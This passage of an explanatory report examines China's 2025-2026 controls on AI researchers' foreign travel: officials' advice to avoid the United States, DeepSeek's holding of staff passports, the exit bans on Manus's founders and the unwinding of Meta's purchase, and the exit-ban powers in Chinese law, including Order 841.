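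They also feared that American companies would acquire advanced technology by buying Chinese firms or licensing their work. Keeping founders at home is a roundabout way to prevent that, because the two sides can negotiate a sale by video call. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials in Zhejiang also took the more direct step of screening potential investors before allowing them to meet company management. The concern about foreign purchases therefore predates Meta's purchase of Manus.

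Another fear was that a foreign government would detain an executive and use them as a bargaining chip in negotiations between China and the United States. The Journal compared this to the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, which wanted to try her for fraud. Soon after her arrest, Donald Trump said he might intervene in the case if it helped him get a trade deal. She spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver. Her case would also explain why the advice extended to American allies, since Canada is one.

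The Decoder also mentions a fear that highly skilled people would move abroad for good. Xiaomeng Lu, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, summed up the message to them as "Stay here, don't run away," according to Newsmax. That was her interpretation, and the short Reuters summary does not list emigration among the official concerns.

Of these four fears, detention best fits the places researchers were told to avoid. A researcher can leak a secret or accept a job almost anywhere, but the risk of arrest at Washington's request is greatest in the United States and countries that cooperate with it.

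### Notice before the trip and questions afterwards

Executives who decided to travel anyway had to report their plans to the authorities before leaving and, on their return, brief them on what they had done and whom they had met. Accounts of Bloomberg's May 2026 story also mention AI staff who had previously only needed to give notice of a trip, and who may have been under the same duty. But the Journal's sources described executives travelling to Western countries, so it is uncertain whether the duty also covered engineers or trips to other places.

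Suppose Lin had gone to a conference in Vancouver under this arrangement. Her company would have submitted the dates and the host's name. Back in Hangzhou, an official might have asked about her evenings, and she would have had to mention a dinner with a former classmate who now works at an American AI company. Border records don't include such details. She might also have skipped the dinner because she expected the question.

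China's published counter-espionage rules describe a similar procedure. The Ministry of State Security issued them in April 2021, and Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021) reproduces them in English. Under Article 9, state security agencies list "key units", which can include companies, and notify each one in writing. They choose them by factors such as industry, secrecy level, foreign contacts and past security incidents. A key unit must give its staff counter-espionage training before they go abroad and interview them when they return. Under Article 15, the agencies also guide research institutions in doing the same for researchers who study or take part in exchanges abroad.

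No source has linked this regulation to the 2025 advice. Under the regulation, the employer interviews the traveller, whereas the Journal's sources described executives briefing the authorities. Still, Article 11 allows state security agencies to guide companies through "reminders and warnings", which could cover much informal travel advice. The regulation does not allow the agencies to refuse a trip, but if a company neglects its duties, they can order it to correct the problem and summon its managers for a talk.

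Some state companies were already stricter. In Global Times' *China adopts new anti-espionage regulation* (2021), an anonymous employee of one in Beijing said it had tightened its rules in 2019. Employees travelling on business to countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada had to report their destinations, agendas and meetings with foreigners. Their direct superiors had to approve the trip before headquarters reviewed it. The company also advised against non-essential visits to countries with a high risk of espionage, and it told some staff to leave their phones and laptops at home. Global Times is state-run, but neither the newspaper nor the employee had an obvious reason to invent such routine details. The 2025 advice resembles these rules but does not require approval.

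### From giving notice to asking permission

When trips only have to be reported, officials who object to one must talk Lin's company out of it or seek an exit ban, which requires legal grounds. An approval requirement lets them stop the trip by withholding consent, so Lin has to convince someone who may know little about her field that a talk in Singapore is worth the risk. If several offices have to agree, as at Shen's university, any of them may be able to stop her.

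Approval also makes an official answerable for the trip. If Lin only has to report a trip to Singapore and she takes a job there, no official has agreed to it, but if an official approved the trip, superiors can ask why. An official who refuses takes a much smaller risk, because nobody will find out whether Lin would have come back, and the missed conference does the office no harm. Officials could therefore become cautious even if they have no particular wish to keep her in China. This is an inference from their incentives, and no reported case confirms it.

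An unsure official may find it easiest not to answer. If the official refuses, Lin or her employer can dispute the decision, perhaps by offering to send a colleague with her. If she hears nothing, she doesn't know whether officials object, want more information or have not opened the file. Some approval systems treat silence as consent after a fixed period, but no such rule appears in the accounts of the Chinese requirement.

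Under an approval requirement, delay hurts the traveller rather than the officials. Suppose the conference lasts one day, Lin submits her papers 21 days ahead, and the office takes 25 days to read them. If she only has to report the trip, she is already home by the time the office finishes, and the officials have lost the chance to object. That gives them a reason to work faster next time. If she needs approval, she has missed the conference and perhaps paid for a flight she couldn't take, while the officials have lost nothing. Her company can reduce this risk by applying earlier, but many invitations, especially to business meetings, come at short notice.

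Requiring only notice can also produce more honest information, because travelers who do not need approval have less reason to hide the purpose of a trip. Someone who does need it may describe a meeting with investors as a holiday. Officials might therefore keep the interview after the trip even when they require approval before it, though it is not known whether they have done so.

### One plan or several decisions

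The events of 2025 and 2026 could be read as steps in one plan, which began with advice, then imposed a duty to ask permission, and then extended that duty to relatives. 吳 cites unnamed experts who describe a policy of controlling key people first and their spouses and children afterwards.

Some evidence points to central direction. Officials in three places gave similar guidance, which would be an odd coincidence without coordination. In mid-February 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, met the country's leading technology entrepreneurs and, according to Newsmax, reminded them of their "sense of national duty". At the end of that month, Dawn reports, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to improve security in areas including AI. That meeting took place on about the day the Journal published its story, so it cannot have prompted advice that officials were already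 giving. Even so, local officials would hardly have needed a detailed plan to understand what their leaders wanted.

The measures look less coordinated. Local officials gave the 2025 advice, and it was unclear whether DeepSeek or the authorities had decided to collect its employees' passports that March. The State Council issued Order 841. Another set of rules, on outbound investment, appeared on 1 June 2026 and took effect a month later. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes them as restrictions on sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders when either is connected with prohibited exports. They could stop Lin's company from posting her to Singapore to teach a restricted technology, but they do not generally cover her holidays.

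Meta's purchase of Manus also seems to have influenced the timing. The sale had heightened official worries, according to the Bloomberg passage that InternetUA quotes. Meta announced it at the end of 2025, and by one of Bloomberg's accounts the travel curbs on private AI staff began early in 2026. That sequence is consistent with a reaction to the sale but does not prove one. Nobody drafting a plan in March 2025 could have foreseen the sale, but officials who already feared foreign purchases might have had stricter measures ready.

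The measures may also appear to have escalated partly because of the order in which journalists learned of them. The unnamed founder cancelled the American trip in 2024, before R1 made DeepSeek famous and before the Journal reported any general advice. Officials had stopped at least one private founder from travelling about two years before Bloomberg reported an approval requirement. At the state company in Beijing, reporting, advice and approval had all been in place since 2019.

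The most likely explanation is that China's leaders wanted tighter control over AI expertise and that different offices pursued it with the powers they had, sometimes in response to events. Bloomberg's sources said in September 2026 that officials planned to add more people to the list, which shows that officials were by then thinking ahead about this measure. It does not show that they already intended to require approval when they advised founders to avoid the United States. An internal document from early 2025 setting out the later steps would be much stronger evidence of a single plan, but none is publicly known.

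## The reports that DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports

On 14 March 2025, two weeks after the Journal's story, the subscription technology news site The Information reported a stricter control at DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu wrote that company executives had in recent weeks barred some employees who developed AI models from travelling abroad freely. They cited three people familiar with the company. Two other people told them that the government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

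The word "freely" may mean that employees could still travel with permission. The Indian broadcaster NDTV read it that way, writing that the aim was to stop key staff leaving the country without approval. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) describes the measure both as a ban and as a request not to go abroad. If employees could get approval, nobody has reported who gave it.

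Both outlets, summarising The Information, report that the hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was holding the passports of some employees, including research and development staff. Kylie Robison wrote in a short post for The Verge that DeepSeek itself had taken them. The Verge Today reproduces her post under the headline *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. The difference may be small in practice, since Liang Wenfeng founded both companies and The Information reported in April 2026 that High-Flyer had paid for DeepSeek's work until then.

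Robison also reports that the stated reason was to protect "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". A company can treat its own research as a trade secret, but only the state can classify it as a state secret. The phrase "could constitute" suggests that officials had not yet classified the work. If they had, the State Secrets Law would have required the staff concerned to get approval for every trip.

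The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, but that it was unclear how many were affected. In 2026 The Next Web wrote of "a handful" of DeepSeek staff but gave no source.

### Who took the decision

The Information's sources said executives gave the order to hand in passports. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether management or the authorities were responsible for it. Both could have been, since executives can pass on an official's wishes as their own instructions.

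The company had reasons to act alone. It was small, it had just become famous, and a competitor that hired a few of its researchers could have learned a great deal. It also seems to have kept some distance from officials. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, met local technology firms on 13 February 2025, and the research firm Trivium China noticed that DeepSeek was missing from the list. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) describes it as more likely that the company declined than that officials failed to invite it, which is a reasonable guess based on DeepSeek's absence.

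The timing suggests official influence. Zhejiang was one of the three places whose officials were advising AI executives against trips to the United States at about the time DeepSeek restricted its staff. The provincial government was also taking an interest in the company's investors. Holding state employees' passports was already routine in the province, so officials there would have known the method.

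Most likely, officials made their worries known and DeepSeek's executives chose to collect passports in response, or felt that they had to. In that case, there might be no written order. A notice to staff citing an official instruction would be much better evidence, but none is public.

If management decided on its own to collect the passports, this was a company's treatment of its employees rather than government policy. If officials asked for it, they were already doing more than advising private AI staff 14 months before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement.

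### What custody does and where it fails

If High-Flyer held Lin's passport, it would need only a safe and a record of staff requests to stop her flying to Singapore. She would have no official order to appeal against, and officials could truthfully say that they had not banned her from travelling.

However, mainland residents visit Hong Kong and Macau on separate permits, and the accounts of DeepSeek mention only passports. If Lin kept her permit, she could meet an American company's recruiter in Hong Kong over a weekend. She could also talk to the recruiter by video from Hangzhou, or take a job with a Chinese competitor across the city. A colleague who had never owned a passport would have none to hand in, and could apply for one later unless the police had registered him as they register state employees.

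An employer's hold on a passport is weakest when the employee resigns. Article 37 of China's Labour Contract Law lets employees resign with 30 days' written notice. After that, the company has no further claim to the passport, and the employee can collect it and leave the country unless an authority has intervened. Article 24 lets a company bar senior staff and others with confidentiality duties from working for competitors for up to two years, but it does not let the company keep them in the country.

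A government that feared losing researchers permanently would therefore want a control that still applied after their contracts ended. The requirement Bloomberg reported in 2026 could be such a control if officials do select people by name. This may be partly why they did not leave travel controls to employers, although no source has given that reason.

### The law on employers who keep passports

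Chinese law gives a private employer little basis for keeping employees' passports. Article 2 of the Passport Law, in force since 2007, forbids any organisation or individual to seize a passport unlawfully, so it would cover High-Flyer even if the staff had contracts only with DeepSeek. Article 15, which does not mention companies, allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security agencies and administrative supervision bodies to take the passport of someone involved in a case they are handling.

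Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law forbids employers to keep the identity cards or other documents of workers they hire. Under Article 84, the labour authorities must order an employer that does so to return the documents by a deadline, and must penalise it under other relevant laws. An employer that keeps a worker's belongings after the contract has lawfully ended also faces a fine of 500 to 2,000 yuan per person and must compensate the worker for any harm. The maximum fine, less than 300 US dollars per person, would be negligible for a hedge fund.

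In its defense, a company could argue that its staff handed in their passports voluntarily, so it seized nothing. It could also argue that Article 9 refers to hiring, so the ban does not cover documents collected years later. The first argument is weak if an employee who refused would have lost her job or her place on an important project. State employers can cite Party and government rules on registered staff, but those rules do not apply to an ordinary engineer at a private firm. If some employees held classified posts, the company would have a better case for controlling their trips, though the approval rule in the State Secrets Law does not mention employers keeping passports.

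Lin could start by asking in writing for her passport. If the company refused, she could complain to the local labour bureau or go to the police. Article 38 would also let her resign without the usual notice and claim severance pay if the company's internal rules broke the law and harmed her rights. She should not report the passport lost to get a second one, because Article 17 of the Passport Law punishes people who obtain a passport by deception.

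All of this depends on whether officials are willing to enforce the law against the company. If the provincial government had encouraged the arrangement, a labour bureau in the same province would have good reason not to act on the complaint. Complaining would also have drawn attention to Lin's wish to travel. No complaint by a DeepSeek employee has become public. This could mean that staff accepted the arrangement, that the company released passports when people asked, or that nobody thought a complaint would help.

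### Investors and recruiters

Investors were reportedly screened before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Firstpost recast this as the government having a say in who may invest, and NDTV as the government having a direct role in deciding who may. Screening investors before meetings is a lesser power than approving their investments, though an investor who cannot get a meeting is unlikely to buy a stake.

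The screening may have changed little at first. Firstpost reports that Liang was reluctant to accept new owners who might influence how he ran the company. But in April 2026, according to The Information, DeepSeek began seeking outside money for the first time, at a valuation above $10 billion. Within days it was in talks with Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation above $20 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek's backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, through which the state finances AI companies.

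All three backers are Chinese, as one would expect if officials were still screening investors, but DeepSeek would have had reason to avoid American money even if they weren't. The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 China's main economic planning agency and other departments told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American capital unless they had advance clearance.

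The claim about recruiters is plausible but has much weaker support. The technology site Noqta wrote in 2026 that Zhejiang's authorities had told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, which a provincial government might do for its best-known start-up. But accounts of The Information's March 2025 report in Firstpost, NDTV and The Decoder mention the investors and no such instruction.

DeepSeek later made investors promise not to recruit its employees or encourage them to start competing companies, according to a Chinese report cited in GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026). Liang reportedly explained the condition in a four-hour online meeting in May. Some of the companies interested in investing, including Tencent and Alibaba, develop their own AI models, so the promise would have protected DeepSeek against domestic competitors.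 Holding employees' passports would not stop them from joining those companies. The condition also shows that management cared enough about keeping its staff to make unusual demands. That makes it somewhat easier to believe that the executives collected the passports on their own initiative in 2025, but the two decisions were more than a year apart.

### How the story changed

The Information's report was about some employees in model development. The Verge called them "DeepSeek engineers" in its headline but "some key employees" in the article. The Decoder's opening sentence says that employees working on AI models must surrender their passports, which readers could easily take to mean all such employees.

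Other outlets assigned responsibility without new evidence. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then a few lines later that High-Flyer did. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* says High-Flyer was "compelled" to store them. The Information's headline used the phrase "national treasure," and Osawa and Liu wrote that DeepSeek's fame had earned it a status akin to one. Firstpost and NDTV both report instead that Xi Jinping's administration had given the company that label.

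In 2026, The Next Web misdated the DeepSeek case to that year. It also applied the reason given at DeepSeek, possible access to state or commercial secrets, to researchers at private AI firms in general. Bloomberg's May story, which ThePrint republished as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises.

AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) credits Bloomberg with reporting that High-Flyer began informally holding some DeepSeek executives' passports in December 2025. ThePrint's copy of the Bloomberg story does not include this claim, and elsewhere the AI Tool Briefing article attributes the December date to a site called Greatandhra. High-Flyer could have collected more passports that December, this time from executives, but the article offers no evidence from anyone in a position to know. The practice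 cannot have started then, because The Information had described the travel restrictions nine months earlier.

These errors date DeepSeek's holding of passports too late, which makes it seem to lead straight into the approval requirement of May 2026. It dates from the weeks after R1's release, around the same time as the advice to avoid the United States and more than a year before Bloomberg's story.

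### DeepSeek's staff since March 2025

It is unclear whether High-Flyer still holds any passports. Bloomberg reported in both May and September 2026 that DeepSeek staff face travel curbs, but neither the republished May text nor InternetUA's account of the September story mentions the company holding passports earlier. The new requirement may have replaced that practice, or the company may still keep the passports and release them when the authorities approve a trip.

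Public appearances are weak evidence of who can travel. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, made a rare public appearance for the company at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in China's Zhejiang province that Chen could reach without a passport. Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026 was online.

The company's papers also don't show how many people have left. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, counted 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five foundational papers and 356 after adding two more, the latest from April 2026. More than half of the 356 had never had an affiliation outside China. The total is cumulative, so it includes people who have since left. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers use an asterisk to mark authors who had left the team, but don't show whether they stayed in China or moved abroad.

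## The exit bans on Manus's founders and the blocked sale to Meta

In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned the founders of Manus to Beijing and told them they could not leave the country. The founders had already moved to Singapore, whereas DeepSeek's engineers were working in Hangzhou when DeepSeek restricted their travel.

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out whole tasks, such as browsing the web and writing up what it finds. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, had earlier run a software company in Wuhan. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version. A Singapore company with nearly the same name followed in about 2023, so the business already had a company outside China when it released Manus in March 2025.

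That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The investment led to a US Treasury inquiry, according to *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The inquiry came before Beijing put pressure on Manus.

In July 2025 the company announced that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). Accounts of what happened to the staff differ. Chambers, relying on press reports, writes that most employees in China moved too. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) mentions layoffs in China, and BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* refers to the layoff of the entire China team. The company probably moved its core engineers and dismissed many of the others. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and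 San Francisco.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China. The sale closed that month, according to the law firm O'Melveny in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), so Meta already owned Manus when China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal. The ministry listed rules that might apply, on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions, but did not find that anyone had broken them.

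### Who could not leave

The Financial Times reported the travel restriction on 25 March 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, had summoned Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing that month. Officials asked them about possible violations of foreign investment rules involving the group's companies in China, according to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. They then told both men to stay in China during the review. The two could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

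Some accounts mention only the chief executive, but they appear to be shortened versions of the same story. Euronews' *China bans Manus founders from leaving country after Meta acquires AI startup* (2026) mentions only the company's "boss" in its first sentence but names both men in its second. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a later Financial Times story, referred to Xiao and other managers, "including" Ji. That could mean more than two people, but no report names a third, and nobody has reported a restriction on Manus's other co-founder, Zhang Tao.

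It is less clear whether this was a formal exit ban, enforced by border officers. According to Chambers, The Wall Street Journal described it on 26 March as guidance not to leave for the time being. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, but this was not quite a denial, because a different body, the NDRC, had held the meeting. Lianhe Zaobao later used the Chinese term for border control, which suggests that border officers had the men's names, but its sources were also anonymous. An oral instruction might have been enough to keep the men in China. Neither is known to have tried to leave, which would have been unwise during an investigation.

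### The order to undo the sale

On 27 April 2026 the NDRC announced that the office that runs security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to revoke it. The one-line statement did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary by a Beijing lawyer, describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

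Under those rules, if a prohibited deal has already gone through, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The decision is final under the Foreign Investment Law, so neither Meta nor Manus could appeal to a higher office or a court.

The decision does not explain why an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as foreign investment in China, but Chambers offers a plausible explanation. The law covers investment made "directly or indirectly," and the word "project" allowed officials to treat the product, its engineers and its technology as a single undertaking that had begun in Beijing. On this reading, changing the registered address did not end China's authority over the undertaking. Singapore's government did not object, and said in July that the intervention had not violated local laws, as reported in Caixin's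 *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

Officials could not seize servers in California or Singapore, but they could keep Manus's two leaders in China. That gave the company a strong reason to cooperate, and presumably Meta too, if it cared about the people it had just hired. No source says officials required the sale to be undone before the men could leave. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people under potential investigation from leaving, so the restriction may have been standard practice.

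Undoing the purchase took months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus's employees from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta also told its own staff to stop using Manus, and that the founders were seeking $1 billion towards a buyback. Early investors, including the Chinese internet group Tencent, were soon planning to buy the company back at about the price Meta had paid. On 11 August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete some of the data they had produced since 29 December.

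Meta had owned Manus for about five months before it closed off its systems. Deleting files and returning shares would not erase what Meta's engineers had learned in that time about how Manus worked.

### How the case stands now

The restriction on the founders appears to be over. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift it, and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. The NDRC still had to approve the final separation from Meta. On 8 October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cited people with knowledge of the matter who said both men were free to leave China.

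Xiao had by then travelled between China and Singapore, and he was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus released a new version of its product. The restriction on him therefore lasted between five and a little over six months. There is no similar public evidence of Ji's movements, only the account of the newspaper's sources.

Also on 8 October, Manus's parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital led the round with IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The investment valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had reportedly paid. In early December, Lianhe Zaobao's column described the business as stable, with more than a hundred employees in Singapore and a continued presence in Japan and San Francisco.

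Chinese officials got much of what they wanted. A person close to the transaction told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had stopped the sale and that Chinese capital now dominated the company's ownership. All 17 jobs Manus advertised in October were in Beijing. But the international headquarters stayed in Singapore, so the order changed the technology's ownership more than its location. It is not known whether Xiao, as the founder of a prominent AI company, now needs approval for each trip out of China.

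### A restriction on two people and a list for many

Officials restricted Xiao and Ji because of one deal, after it had closed and the core team had left the country. Lin has sold nothing and is not under investigation. If she is on the list, she must get approval before every trip because officials worry about what she might take with her or fear she won't come back.

Xiao could wait for Manus to separate from Meta, but Lin has no such event to wait for because nobody has explained how a name comes off the list. She can still go abroad if officials agree, whereas Xiao apparently could not visit his own headquarters for months.

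Neither an exit ban nor an approval requirement can make someone return from abroad. Xiao and Ji came within the authorities' reach by attending a meeting, and founders who receive a similar summons may now hesitate to go. An approval requirement in 2025 would have given officials an earlier opportunity to intervene, because Manus's engineers had to leave China before they could settle in Singapore. But officials would have had to recognise that the engineers were relocating, and a request for a week in Singapore looks harmless. A traveller with permission for a week can also fail to return.

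### How a move abroad can avoid an export licence

Chinese technology companies often set up holding companies in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. Some also move their headquarters to Singapore to distance themselves from China, a practice commonly called "Singapore-washing" (Forster and Kua, 2026, *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'*). According to Asia Times, a Singapore address gives these companies access to Western investors who cannot or will not fund a company based in China. The engineers and code often stay in China, but Manus moved its core team to Singapore as well.

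Export licensing depends on an identifiable transfer. If Lin's company wants to sell a listed technology to an American buyer, it has to apply for a licence, and officials can refuse before the technology leaves China. The company could instead open an office in Singapore and move Lin and nine colleagues there. Because they know how the product works and why earlier designs failed, they could write a new version there within a year for the company to sell. Chinese rules can treat a transfer of technology through people as an export, but officials would have to notice the transfer, and the company has little reason to report it.

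A licence may not have been necessary. Chambers notes that the relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The public record does not show whether any part of Manus fell under it. No authority has publicly found that the company broke the technology export rules. The only known legal basis for blocking the sale was the security review of foreign investment, which governs who may buy a business, and officials applied it after the technology had already left China.

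Soon after the decision, a Chinese commentary with semi-official backing explained it. The commentary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, objects to the whole sequence in which the company developed its technology with domestic resources, presented itself as Singaporean, and then sought a foreign buyer. It adds that the state had never prohibited companies from investing abroad. That claim suited state media's effort to reassure businesses at the time, but it also fits the outcome, since Manus kept its Singapore headquarters.

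Semafor (2026) found that a growning number of analysts and executives thought Meta and Manus had simply mishandled the deal, and that the decision had not closed the route through Singapore. They may be right that Singapore still works as a business base. But a founder who hopes to sell to an American technology company would still have reason to worry, because the review took place after the move and the sale were complete.

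### Limits on American money and on moving staff

Guidance reportedly issued in late April told leading AI firms to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. This restricts firms at an earlier stage than a sale. Manus shows why officials might care about a minority stake. Benchmark invested a few months before the company left Beijing, and the Treasury's inquiry gave Manus a reason to look less Chinese. A start-up without American investors has less need to move, although it may still want foreign customers.

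Around the same time, China's securities regulator was tightening its treatment of companies that hold their Chinese business through an offshore parent to list abroad, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). But officials were not excluding all dollar investors. Lianhe Zaobao describes IDG, which co-led Manus's October round, as a long-established dollar fund.

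The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026, deals more directly with relocation. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, Article 13 forbids investors to move prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission, out of China by sending technicians abroad, arranging for people to work there, organising training there or giving technical guidance across borders. The lawyers describe these as familiar ways to disguise exports of controlled technology, which suggests that officials had other companies in mind besides Manus.

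Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investment that may affect national security. Supporting rules have yet to specify which investments it covers and who must file. The regulation also applies to individuals who live in China. The law firm Reed Smith points out that earlier rules dealt mainly with companies, so they might not have covered a founder who set up a foreign company in his own name.

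If Order 837 had been in force when Manus left China, officials could have examined Xiao's stake in the Singapore company and the transfer of the engineers before any buyer appeared. Article 13 would have stopped the transfer only if the technology was on a control list, and Chambers shows that this is doubtful. The security review could cover more, but its scope is unsettled.

The fines are small compared with a $2 billion sale. An investor can be fined up to 10% of the amount invested, and a responsible executive up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A founder who puts little money into a new foreign company would therefore risk only a small fine as an investor. The power to confiscate illegal gains and order investors to dispose of foreign shares is a much stronger deterrent, because investors could lose the proceeds of the sale.

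Order 837 regulates investors, so if Lin resigns and takes a job in Singapore with a firm that has no Chinese investors, there may be no outbound investment to review. The approval requirement could still stop her from leaving if her name stayed on the list after she resigned.

### Whether the case led to the approval requirement

Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily connected with Manus, which did not rule out a link. Many articles cover the two stories together, suggesting that one caused the other, but explicit claims of a causal link are harder to find. In August 2026 the Thai news site RYT9 ran a headline naming Meta's bid as the presumed trigger, but the article is about Order 841, a separate measure.

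The people reportedly on the list do not fit well with a policy designed around Manus. Such a policy would probably have started with founders who had foreign investors or an offshore parent company and might soon sell. Bloomberg's sources described staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which was about to be sold to an American company, and the list included researchers who had no company to sell. Officials had also been discouraging some founders from travelling since 2024, before Manus existed as a product.

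Order 837 is a closer match, because it covers both the foreign company and the transfer of staff. But the State Council approved it on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC blocked the sale, so it cannot have been a response to the block. Officials may have written some clauses with Manus in mind after the December announcement, though a regulation this broad had probably been in preparation for longer.

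The Manus case probably hastened or widened a policy with older origins. It gave officials who already wanted tighter travel controls a strong argument, because the company's core team had left China within months, apparently without anyone stopping it, and the government then had to undo Meta's completed purchase.

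## The legal power to stop a citizen leaving, and the rules of September 2026

When officials told Manus's founders to stay in China in March 2026, existing law already let the government stop them from leaving. Since July 2013, the Exit and Entry Administration Law has allowed central government departments to stop citizens at the border without accusing them of an offence. Order 841, which took effect in September 2026, added a narrower power over people who break export-control or technology-trade rules.

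### Bans on people who have broken no rule

Chinese citizens can normally leave the country once a border officer has checked their passport. Article 12 of the *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lists the exceptions, such as criminal suspects, people still serving a sentence and parties to civil cases whom a court has ordered to stay. Article 12(5) adds a much vaguer exception. In the Chinese text kept online by CECC, a US government commission on China, it covers people who may endanger national security and interests, if a department of the State Council decides not to let them leave.

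A ministry could use this against Lin without evidence that she had leaked anything or planned to. It could argue that a conversation in Singapore might help an American competitor and so endanger the country. The law does not define national interests or require the ministry to hear her side first. The word "and" between security and interests may limit this power. Read literally, it requires that a person endanger both, so a purely commercial loss might not be enough. Song and Guan translate the phrase with "or", which would remove that limit.

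Under the 1985 exit law, officials could refuse a citizen permission to leave on security grounds only if they believed that the departure would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. The current law, which replaced it, requires only that the person may endanger national security or interests.

Article 12(5) sets no maximum length for an exit ban. Article 65 requires the department to lift a ban promptly once the grounds for it no longer exist, but a ministry worried about what Lin knows could argue that they exist for as long as her knowledge is useful. The ban would also cover weekends in Hong Kong, because the law counts travel from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as an exit.

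The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has a similar power under Article 33 of the Anti-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023. According to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), the ministry may bar citizens from leaving for "a certain period" if they might harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad, even if they are not suspected of spying. A provincial state security office can bar suspected spies from leaving without going to the ministry.

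Despite the law's name, Article 70 also applies the law's provisions to the agencies' work against other threats to national security. The words "significant losses" make Article 33 slightly stricter than Article 12(5), but this may matter little in practice because the ministry is a department of the State Council and could presumably use Article 12(5) instead.

### What Order 841 added

Order 841 is dated 22 July, nine days before its publication (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). Much of the order concerns other matters, such as safety warnings for tourists and the agencies that help people with travel documents. Article 4 contains three grounds for an exit ban, according to *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation of the opening articles by the China newsletter Sinocism. The table compares these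 grounds with the powers in the two laws.

| Provision | Who decides | When it applies | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | A State Council department | The person may endanger national security and interests | No limit given |
| Anti-Espionage Law, Article 33, first paragraph | Ministry of State Security | The person may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests after leaving | "A certain period", with no maximum |
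| Anti-Espionage Law, Article 33, second paragraph | A state security agency at provincial level or above | Suspected espionage | No limit given |
| Order 841, Article 4, first paragraph | Immigration authorities | Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Order 841, Article 4, second paragraph | A State Council department or a provincial government | Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | Six months to three years after the person returns |
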